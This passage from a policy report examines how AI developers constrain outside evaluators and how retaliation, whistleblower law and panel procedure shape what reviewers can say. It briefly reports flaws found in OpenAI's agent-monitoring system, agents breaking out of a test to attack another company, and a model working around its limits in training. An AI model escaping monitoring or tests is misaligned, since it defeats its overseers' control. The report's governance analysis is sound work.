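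METR says in a footnote that it knew its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. METR's reviewers faced the same pressure as Member 7 even though they took no fee, but they did accept about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't tell which sentences the pressure changed. However, reviewers who only wanted to please OpenAI would probably not have volunteered that it had affected their work.

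METR and Redwood praised OpenAI's openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent. The policy writer Anton Leicht complained that evaluators get six days and then have to explain what they weren't allowed to do. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able, in future, to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

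### A pilot with a thinner public record

The same two nonprofits also did other work inside OpenAI that summer, under stricter rules on publication. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that one researcher from each tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts and used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

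The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

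Earlier that month, OpenAI had told Reuters that it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether the redactions were major. The pilot's terms were more restrictive. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency next time.

### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Reuters also saw a contract, of a kind the companies already use, that can bar evaluators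 from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

The companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* first received private reports and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the much stronger rights that Anthropic had given METR by mid-October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, and that the company compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks.

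OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. The most detailed account of the terms is for Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) give most of the details.

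| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims about specific models and periods |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI approves, though Apollo can suggest others |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything it finds technically infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property, but not data that are merely unfavourable |
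| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories only | Confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion |
| What the reviewer may say about redactions | It can dispute them publicly without revealing the contents | It can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo works under two further restrictions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so that employee can't raise a safety concern with Apollo in private.

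In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people outside the approved list.

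Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible partners but fell short of its chief executive's September pledge of employee-level access. He points out that the company presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The four assessors' work also varies in scope. METR sets its own priorities, but in the first phase only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work.

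Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and METR is so far the only one on the highest. Evaluators on the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights afterwards. Starting small may be sensible with an unfamiliar partner, but it also means SecureBio's future access and publication rights depend on the company it is judging.

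The record since then is short but mildly encouraging. METR's website lists its reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August report, dated 20 October and 5 November. OpenAI signed METR up again less than four weeks after METR and Redwood had publicised weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system, so METR kept its access despite a critical finding. But OpenAI was under heavy political pressure then and might be less welcoming once that fades. Apollo announced two reports, which will be the first real test of its terms on redaction and confirmation.

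### What the companies have reason to protect

Companies have sound reasons for some of these limits. A developer's secrets may be easier to steal from a small nonprofit with access to them than from the developer. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, but METR believes that no sensitive information leaked in either incident. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes regular reviews of who can see what, and security tests at least once a year. Having outsiders inspect such measures, and having reviewers work on company devices in a controlled room, would address most of this concern without restricting what reviewers can conclude.

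The companies also fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals. According to Reuters, they have discussed having employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Observers would make other employees more guarded. A ban on working for two developers would shrink an already small supply of evaluators and tie each one to a single company. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company seems to have applied such a ban to METR as a whole, though a ban may still apply to individual evaluators. Confidentiality agreements, enforced by revoking the certification of anyone who breaks them, address leaks directly.

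Trade secrets are hardest to handle when they are also evidence about risk. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI removed part of one agent's name on grounds of intellectual property, which probably mattered to few readers. It also removed some context about how the main model had been trained and used, which could help outsiders judge whether other models might behave the same way. Readers can't weigh OpenAI's reasons for that second redaction, but an arbiter cleared to read the passage could.

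Some details are dangerous no matter who publishes them. A working method for escaping OpenAI's monitoring would be useful to attackers until the company fixed the flaw, and instructions for making a pathogen would never be safe to publish. This danger justifies delaying or withholding such details, but not hiding that reviewers found a way to escape monitoring or whether anyone outside the company has checked the fix.

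### Rules for access

Kalkar and colleagues set out procedures that would cover most stages of Member 7's review. Before testing begins, the evaluator would record a plan stating the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence needed. The body that licenses evaluators would judge whether the evaluator's requests were proportionate to the question and the risk. The evaluator would have to document and justify any later change to the plan, and the final report would separate the planned tests from exploratory work. If the company narrowed the question halfway through, the record would show it. But a plan can't anticipate everything. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, learned what data to ask for only after they had begun.

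The evaluator would also log each further request for information, with its reason, date and importance to the assessment. A company that objected would have to propose an alternative. If the two sides still disagreed, an impartial arbitration authority would make a binding decision. This procedure is modelled on the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets online platforms ask to amend researchers' data requests if they offer other ways to meet them.

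The arbiter would have to work quickly, because a ruling that took a week would come after reviewers on a two-day visit had left. One remedy is to extend the review by the length of any dispute and delay the launch until the review ends, so that the company gains nothing by arguing.

If evidence is still missing, Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding. If the panel ignores missing documents, a company gains by withholding one that would turn the panel against its model. If the panel instead answers "insufficient evidence" and the model needs four positive votes, the company fails to get approval whether or not it hands the document over. This protection fails if the company may release the model unless four members object.

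Kalkar and colleagues give an example from Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its algorithm. The agency failed to give the state's auditor complete and timely data, which impeded later audits. Apollo's agreement does a little to prevent this, because Apollo's reports will list the questions it could not assess.

### Rules for publication

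Under the same proposal, a company would get a defined opportunity to respond to the final findings. It could fix the problem and have the evaluator retest, or explain why it disagrees. A separate panel of evaluators would examine technical disputes, and unresolved ones would stay visible in the record. Because the findings would already be final, complaints about emphasis and tone would appear beside the report without changing its wording. A deadline of, say, 14 days would also prevent the company from delaying publication by replying slowly.

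But companies often catch real mistakes in drafts, and showing readers both the original and the revised version would keep that benefit. When Anthropic was revising part of its February risk report, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences.

Kalkar and colleagues propose protecting confidential material by giving different readers different versions of the findings. The company and the licensing body would receive the full report, and so would a regulator or court if the problems called for action. An arbiter would see only the parts relevant to a dispute. A business using the model would learn how it performed in that business's setting, but not the developer's secrets. Standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymized results from many evaluations. The public would get a statement of what the evaluator examined, the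 overall result and its limitations.

This arrangement meets the companies' concerns about secrets and dangerous details better than a veto does, because someone other than the company can compare the public statement with the full report. In OpenAI's monitoring pilot, the company was the only named recipient of the full report. The arrangement's weak point is the choice of second reader. If the ministry in the seven-member case also wanted the model released, giving it the confidential report would do little to protect Member 7's findings.

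Developers and evaluators could write many of these rules into their contracts today, including an arbitration clause. But a contract for one review can't oblige the company to allow another. Leicht proposes that the US government back evaluators' access, at first through informal White House pressure, but preferably through legislation. He argues that evaluators could be more adversarial if companies no longer chose whether to admit them. He concedes that familiarity with the companies could still keep evaluators from noticing problems, so the government would have to oversee them too.

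## Retaliation against individuals, and the laws against it

Even a reviewer who can read all of a company's files needs its staff to explain them, and the staff could lose their jobs for doing so. The reviewer may also face a lawsuit, a public attack or a travel ban. Unlike a cut to the panel's budget, this retaliation harms one person, and the other members can avoid it by keeping quiet.

### Six ways to make one person pay

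The last column of the table refers to the dissent condition, *e* + *d* · *v* > *q* · *c*. It also describes an employee deciding whether to talk to a reviewer, if *d* is the chance that what she says changes the finding.

| Punishment | Who can impose it | Who notices | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | The person's employer, sometimes to please a client | Colleagues at once, and the public if someone tells the press | Raises *c*, and raises *q* in the eyes of those who stay |
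| Loss of equity (shares earned as pay) | The company that issued the shares | Often only the person affected | Raises *c*, sometimes by several years' salary |
| Lawsuits and document demands | Any company or person with a plausible legal claim | Anyone who follows the case, though few people do | Raise *c* through fees and lost time, and raise *q* if the documents show who talked |
| Travel bans | Governments | Everyone, if the government announces them | Raise *c*, and lower *d* if the reviewer can't reach the site |
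| Public attacks | Companies, officials, campaigners | Everyone | Raise *c*, and lower *e* if respected colleagues believe them |
| Exclusion from future work | Companies, ministries, funders | Almost nobody | Raises *c* |

Exclusion is the hardest form of retaliation to prove. If Member 4 votes for delay and no AI company asks her to consult again, she can't tell whether the companies are punishing her or just prefer someone else.

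### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three researchers it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. One of the reporters soon named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Common Dreams quoted the company as saying that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, as replying that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers".

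All three had worked on making OpenAI's models easier for people to check. Korbak belonged to the team that dealt with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and he says he warned colleagues that METR would get too little access. Balesni was trying to persuade AI companies not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read. Wang had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development.

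The *Journal* published a longer account later in October, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It traces the affair to a 1 September article in The Information, a technology news site, about the design of OpenAI's new model, Astra. OpenAI began looking for the article's source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was one of the three outsiders who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. A week later OpenAI called the researchers to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

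Korbak says the company told him he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". He replies that talking to METR was his job, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal he shared. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake, through access she had asked the company to remove almost a year earlier, and reported it immediately. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

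OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express printed in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the investigation had found a breach beyond what the researchers described, that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private. A spokeswoman later told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, that this was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that the company had no problem with Wang's access itself.

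Some of the evidence supports OpenAI, which had let these people criticise it in public. On 11 September Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad that he was allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The petition that Wang signed had nearly 1,400 signatures, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, so signing it can't by itself explain why OpenAI picked her. The company also had reason to worry about spies, because police had arrested a man for allegedly bugging its meetings a few weeks before the dismissals, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports.

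Other facts make the company's account harder to accept. The researchers say that OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled, and little remains of the reasons they did hear after the spokeswoman's concessions. Koch and two co-authors (2026) note in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed the White House accord, which commits companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. They support AI whistleblowers for a living, so they are not neutral, but the dates are right. Balesni has offered a less sinister explanation. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as half hoping for "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

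As in the case of Member 6, the useful test is whether someone with the opposite view would have received the same penalty. Here, the question is whether OpenAI would have dismissed a salesman who used disappearing messages with an approved business partner. Korbak says such messages are normal security practice in Silicon Valley. Only OpenAI knows how it has treated other employees who used them, and it hasn't disclosed this.

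The three don't fit the term "whistleblower" well under either their own account or OpenAI's. They say they were doing their jobs and revealed nothing secret. OpenAI says they gave secrets to a private researcher, and whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report to a manager or a public authority.

### What the dismissals do to everyone else

The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. An engineer at the company might know that the model worked around its limits during training. If she values honesty at 1 and the right result at 10, and sees a 10% chance that her account will change the panel's finding, the left side of the dissent condition is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. She values her job and shares at 20. If she sees a 5% chance of losing them for talking, her expected loss is 1 and she talks. If she raises that estimate to 15% because three colleagues who dealt with reviewers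 have just lost their jobs, her expected loss is 3 and she says nothing.

A vague reason makes this worse. If OpenAI had said that the three sent a particular design document to someone without clearance, other employees could avoid doing that and keep talking to METR. Since it named no document, the safest course for them is to avoid outsiders altogether. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. He is an interested witness reporting what others told him, but cautious people would behave that way. Privacy is a weak reason for OpenAI's silence here, because the people whose privacy is at stake have asked for an explanation.

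*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) lists self-censorship by employees as one limit of such reviews, in which outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety rules. When employees self-censor, problems that few people know about are the least likely to reach the reviewer. Suppose ten engineers know of a flaw and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it to the reviewer. She then has a 97% chance of hearing about it. If fear cuts each engineer's chance of mentioning it to 5%, her chance of hearing about it falls to 40%. If only two engineers know, the same fear cuts her chance from 51% to about 10%.

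OpenAI has had similar disputes before. In April 2024 it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* repeats his claim that he had earlier received a formal warning for sending the board a memo about the company's poor security. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. In each case OpenAI cited misconduct, the person denied it, and outsiders had no way to check. Some or all of these dismissals may have been deserved, but an employee who thinks they might not have been could still be deterred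 from speaking to a reviewer.

Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three researchers asked OpenAI not to use their dismissal as a "pretext" for dropping its partnerships with outside assessors. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors six weeks later, so it did not give up outside assessment. Korbak had also asked for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo includes one, a list of approved staff, but an engineer who isn't on the list can't approach Apollo in confidence, so she would still keep quiet even though the rule is clear.

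### Agreements never to criticise

Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and its documents let it cancel the vested equity (equity already earned) of anyone who refused. The agreement also forbade people to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, OpenAI released former employees from them and let Kokotajlo keep his equity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

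Altman's last point may well be true, but it is little comfort, because OpenAI had no reason to take the savings of people who had signed to protect them. The secrecy clause also kept employees from learning how many others had signed or refused.

Such a promise would affect Member 6 directly. Panels recruit former employees for their knowledge of how a company works in practice. A former employee who has promised not to criticise the company can approve its model freely but risks a lawsuit if she explains why she wants to delay it. The company would hardly need to watch her, because publishing her reasons would breach the promise. So *q* is close to 1 in the dissent condition.

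In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements and to let staff take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation. The last of these requests comes closest to what a review panel needs, and lawmakers have done least about it. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, wrote to Altman asking how OpenAI protected whistleblowers, to judge whether the federal government should step in.

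### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify, and either side in an American lawsuit can send one to people outside the case. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its plan to change its corporate structure, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised the plan, including Encode and the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home one evening with a demand that covered his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then campaigning for SB 53, a California law on AI safety.

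OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. Encode said Musk was not funding it. The question was fair to ask in the lawsuit, but messages with legislators about a different subject would do little to answer it. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem "great" and that saying so might put his whole career at risk.

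A demand of this kind takes the sender little extra work, because its lawyers are already working on the case. A small organisation may spend weeks searching its files. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said that insurers declined to cover his group after such a demand. A subpoena to a review panel could do more damage. If a court lets the company obtain panel notes that record which engineers spoke to Member 7, the company learns whom to blame. Engineers who foresee this will raise their estimate of *q* before anyone sends a subpoena.

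### Visa bans on European campaigners

Governments can punish reviewers in ways that companies can't. In a case from the oversight of online platforms, the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States on 23 December 2025. One was Thierry Breton, who as an EU commissioner had championed the Digital Services Act, the bloc's law on online platforms. The others ran organisations that track hate speech and disinformation. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, accused the five of organised efforts to make American platforms censor American opinions. The European Commission condemned the bans, and Breton compared them to the McCarthy era.

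Breton had left office more than a year earlier. A fixed term would not have protected him, since a government can impose a visa ban on someone long after they leave office. The ban was most serious for Imran Ahmed, a British campaigner who lives legally in the United States with his American family. He went to court, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

Similar bans could easily disrupt an AI panel with foreign members, although these were not aimed at AI reviewers. Most of the leading developers are American, and much of the review work happens in their offices. A foreign member who voted against a model the ministry favoured might be unable to attend the next inspection. She would have few remedies, because courts give governments wide discretion over who may enter the country, and laws against retaliation mostly apply to employers.

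### Three laws and three people

Whistleblower laws protect certain people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain recipients, and they forbid certain parties to punish them for it. If the law doesn't cover the person, the wrongdoing, the recipient, or the party that retaliates, the person gets no protection. This section examines how these laws would apply to an employee of the developer, an auditor working under contract, and an unpaid member of an outside panel.

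#### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects frontier developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may warn the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The warning must concern a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic" risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers can't use contracts to prevent such warnings. Once an employee shows that her warning contributed to her dismissal, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That rule would help most in disputes like those at OpenAI, where the outcome depends on the employer's real reason.

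SB 53 sets a high threshold for protecting whistleblowers. Suppose an OpenAI employee had warned in June 2026 that agents might break out of a test and attack another company. Agents did this in July, but nobody died and the damage was probably far below $1 billion. SB 53 would have protected the employee only if she reasonably feared something much worse or could point to a breach of the law.

SB 53's list of recipients does not include outside reviewers. The engineer who knows about the model's behaviour in training could safely tell the attorney general, but if she told Member 7, she would be relying on the company's goodwill. SB 53 also does not protect Member 7 or a contracted auditor, because neither is an employee of the developer. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered contractors and even "unpaid advisors" who worked on such risks, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

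#### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bipartisan federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in the Senate in May 2025. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that they would need to have acted in good faith, but would not need to prove that anyone broke the law. The bill protects warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues regard this standard as the bill's main strength, and note that federal law has applied it to government employees for decades. According to Congress.wiki, the House version protects internal reports as well as reports to outside recipients, including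 regulators, law enforcement agencies and members of Congress.

The bill's definition of "employer" could leave some reviewers without protection against the developer. The text published by the U.S. Congress defines an employer as someone who pays a person in exchange for work. A consultant whom the developer pays directly would be protected against the developer. An auditor on the staff of an audit firm would be protected against her firm but, on a plain reading, not against the developer, because the developer pays the firm and not her. A reviewer paid from a pooled fund would also lack protection against the developer, so the best protection against financial pressure could leave her without legal protection. An unpaid panel member would have no employer under this definition. A small fee from the developer might bring her under the bill, but it would give the developer some control over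 her income.

Congress has not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written in favour of it. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the defence bill as also in doubt by mid-November. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both houses, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and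 colleagues, 2026) reports that voters seem to have given them a mandate to act on AI.

Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken SB 53's protection for employees in California. The bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to its co-author's office, quoted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Lau and colleagues relay a report that a new draft would override only state laws that are less strict, so the effect on SB 53 would depend on the final wording.

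#### The EU's whistleblower directive

Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has applied the bloc's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects more people than the other two laws, including employees, self-employed contractors, the staff of contractors, volunteers, and non-executive members of a company's governing bodies. It also lists more kinds of retaliation, including blacklisting, damage to someone's reputation and the early cancellation of a contract for services. If a person reports a breach and then suffers harm at work, whoever caused the harm must prove that they had other grounds for their action.

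The EU's whistleblower directive would probably cover an unpaid member of an outside panel as a volunteer, although no court seems to have decided the question for an AI panel. But it protects her only if she reports a breach of the law, and a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken the law. To be protected, she must also normally report through official channels, and may go public only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. The directive works through the national laws of EU members, so it would do little for a reviewer who lives in California and examines a Californian company.

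| | Employee of the developer | Auditor under contract | Unpaid panel member |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Protected if her job involves safety and she warns a listed recipient | Unprotected | Unprotected |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Protected, even after she leaves | Protected against whoever pays her, which may not be the developer | Probably unprotected |
| EU directive (in force for the AI Act) | Protected if she reports a breach | Protected if she reports a breach | Probably protected if she reports a breach |

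An unpaid panel member in the United States therefore has almost no legal protection. Even the people these laws cover are only partly protected, because the laws protect reports and a reviewer's main work is to make judgements. When Member 4 votes for delay because the tests were too short, she is judging the evidence inadequate, not reporting a breach or an imminent danger to an authority. A company that ended her consulting work over that vote would probably break none of these laws.

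### Closing the gaps

The simplest change would be to protect people based on the work they do. A law could forbid anyone to punish a reviewer for a good-faith finding, whether or not they pay her. It could also add accredited reviewers to the people employees may talk to. SB 1047's phrase about unpaid advisors shows that legislators can write such a clause in a few words.

The right should cover only disclosures to reviewers who have clearance and a duty of confidentiality, since companies will otherwise object that it lets employees leak secrets in the name of safety. If Member 7 may lawfully see the company's training records, an engineer who explains them to him has leaked nothing. The objection still applies to whatever the company withholds from reviewers. Anthropic, for example, does not let its staff share model architecture with METR, and the architecture of new models was what worried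 Balesni. Employees need at least one outsider they may tell about such subjects, perhaps a regulator with secure facilities.

#### Safe harbour

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue outside researchers who test their models in good faith, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts. These promises, called safe harbours, would cover only researchers who follow the usual rules for reporting security flaws, such as giving the company time to fix a problem before describing it in public. The promise about accounts matters because a company's terms of use often forbid the tests that would expose a dangerous model, and losing an account can end a project faster than a lawsuit would.

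The proposal has a precedent in computer security, where the US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith research under the main federal hacking law. The proposal is written for independent researchers, so a panel would need to adapt it. Member 7 has signed a confidentiality agreement, and a company could sue him for breaking it even if the company had promised not to sue over the tests. His contract should rule out lawsuits over any finding published under the panel's procedure, but leave the company free to sue over deliberate theft of secrets. Someone other than the company also has to decide what counts as good faith, because otherwise the company can withdraw its promise when it dislikes the findings.

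#### Indemnity and legal defence funds

The cost of defending a lawsuit can ruin a reviewer even if she is sure to win. An indemnity is a promise to cover her legal costs and any damages. Suppose 3 of the 4 units of harm Member 4 fears are legal costs. A full indemnity then lowers *c* from 4 to 1 and the expected punishment from 2 to 0.5. That is less than the value of 1 she places on an honest vote, so she votes honestly even if she is sure the others will give in.

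To be worth anything, the promised indemnity must cover subpoenas as well as lawsuits, since the nonprofits in the Musk case were subpoenaed but were never defendants. It must pay bills as they arrive, because a reviewer with a mortgage can't wait three years to be reimbursed. It must also continue after her term ends, or a company could wait until she leaves to sue. The money should come from the pooled fund or an independent trust, since a company that was suing a reviewer while paying for her defence could withhold the money to win its case.

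An indemnity that covers everything would also protect a member who sold the company's secrets or took a bribe, the same drawback that *Plata o Plomo?* finds in full immunity. The fund could first pay for every member's defence, then recover the money from anyone a court finds guilty of deliberate wrongdoing. Organisations that support whistleblowers could provide some of this protection to company employees, whom a panel's own fund would not normally cover.

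Insurance and defence funds can't replace a lost career or lift a travel ban. A panel could continue a departing member's pay for a year or two if she lost other work because of retaliation, though someone would have to judge whether retaliation was the cause. If a foreign member can't enter the country, the panel could meet elsewhere or insist on secure remote access. Either would reduce the ban's effect but not eliminate it.

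#### A duty to publish pressure

A panel could also commit to publishing every attempt to pressure its members. The record would include legal threats, demands for documents, calls to a member's employer, hints about future work and warnings that the panel might lose access. It would leave out reasoned criticism of the panel's findings, however harsh, and give the accused party space to reply. Members should have to report each attempt within days, before anyone knows how the vote will go, so that nobody can invent one afterwards to explain an unpopular decision.

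A company has more to lose from pressuring a panel member if the panel publishes the threats, since customers and legislators will hear of them too. But publication can also frighten later reviewers, because a panel that announced only "the company has sued Member 4" would be passing on the company's warning. The panel can reduce this effect by reporting its response in the same notice, for instance that the fund is paying for her lawyers, that she keeps her seat and that the review will take as long as planned. If it can't truthfully report any of that, its members have good reason to be afraid, and the panel should secure money for legal defense before it starts publishing the threats.

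## Pressure among members inside the panel

Laws against retaliation rarely cover what panel members do to each other in meetings. A bloc of members can silence a colleague by using the panel's own procedure or by making it embarrassing for her to object, without suing or dismissing her.

### Agendas, drafts and consensus

Suppose Member 1 now chairs the seven-member panel. Four members still prefer more tests to a full release, so a vote between the two would delay the model. Member 1 adds a third option, a limited release to selected customers. Members 6 and 7 like this option best, but Members 4 and 5 like it least because they think it would put the model into use while making it look tested.

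| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Full release | Limited release | Delay |
| 4 and 5 | Delay | Full release | Limited release |
| 6 and 7 | Limited release | Delay | Full release |

Member 1 first asks the panel to choose between delay and a limited release, and the limited release wins 5–2. He then asks it to choose between the limited release and a full one, and the full release wins 5–2. Everyone voted sincerely, yet the panel has approved a release that four of its seven members would rather have delayed. Members 6 and 7 could have prevented this by voting for delay in the first round, but only if they had known the second vote was coming.

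Controlling the agenda also works in practice. In the 1970s, Michael Levine and Charles Plott designed the agenda for a meeting where their flying club would decide what aircraft to buy, and the club chose the fleet Levine and Plott wanted. In later laboratory experiments, committees mostly voted as the two had predicted from the agenda.

Whoever writes the draft has a similar advantage. If the drafter leaves out a finding, another member has to notice, ask to restore it and defend it. This is harder when the draft arrives the night before the meeting. A member employed by a large company can ask her staff to read it, but Member 4 has a class to teach, so her objections the next morning will be incomplete. Colleagues with planes to catch will feel that she is holding them up.

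A consensus rule adds to the pressure on members, because a single objection stops the whole panel. It also favours deletion over inclusion, since a sentence survives only if nobody blocks it. If each member independently has a 5% chance of blocking a strong sentence, that sentence has a 70% chance of surviving in a panel of seven and a 7% chance in a panel of 52. Large panels that work by consensus therefore tend to produce mild reports even without a coalition, so a coalition's influence is hard to detect.

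A bloc can also isolate an objector by talking to her possible allies one at a time and then telling her that she is the only one left. This lowers her estimate of *d* in the dissent condition. It can also lower *e* if she was counting on the respect of colleagues who now seem to disagree with her. The other members can see who is objecting, so *q* is close to 1 for any punishment they can impose themselves, such as leaving her out of the next drafting group.

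### Experiments on going along with a group

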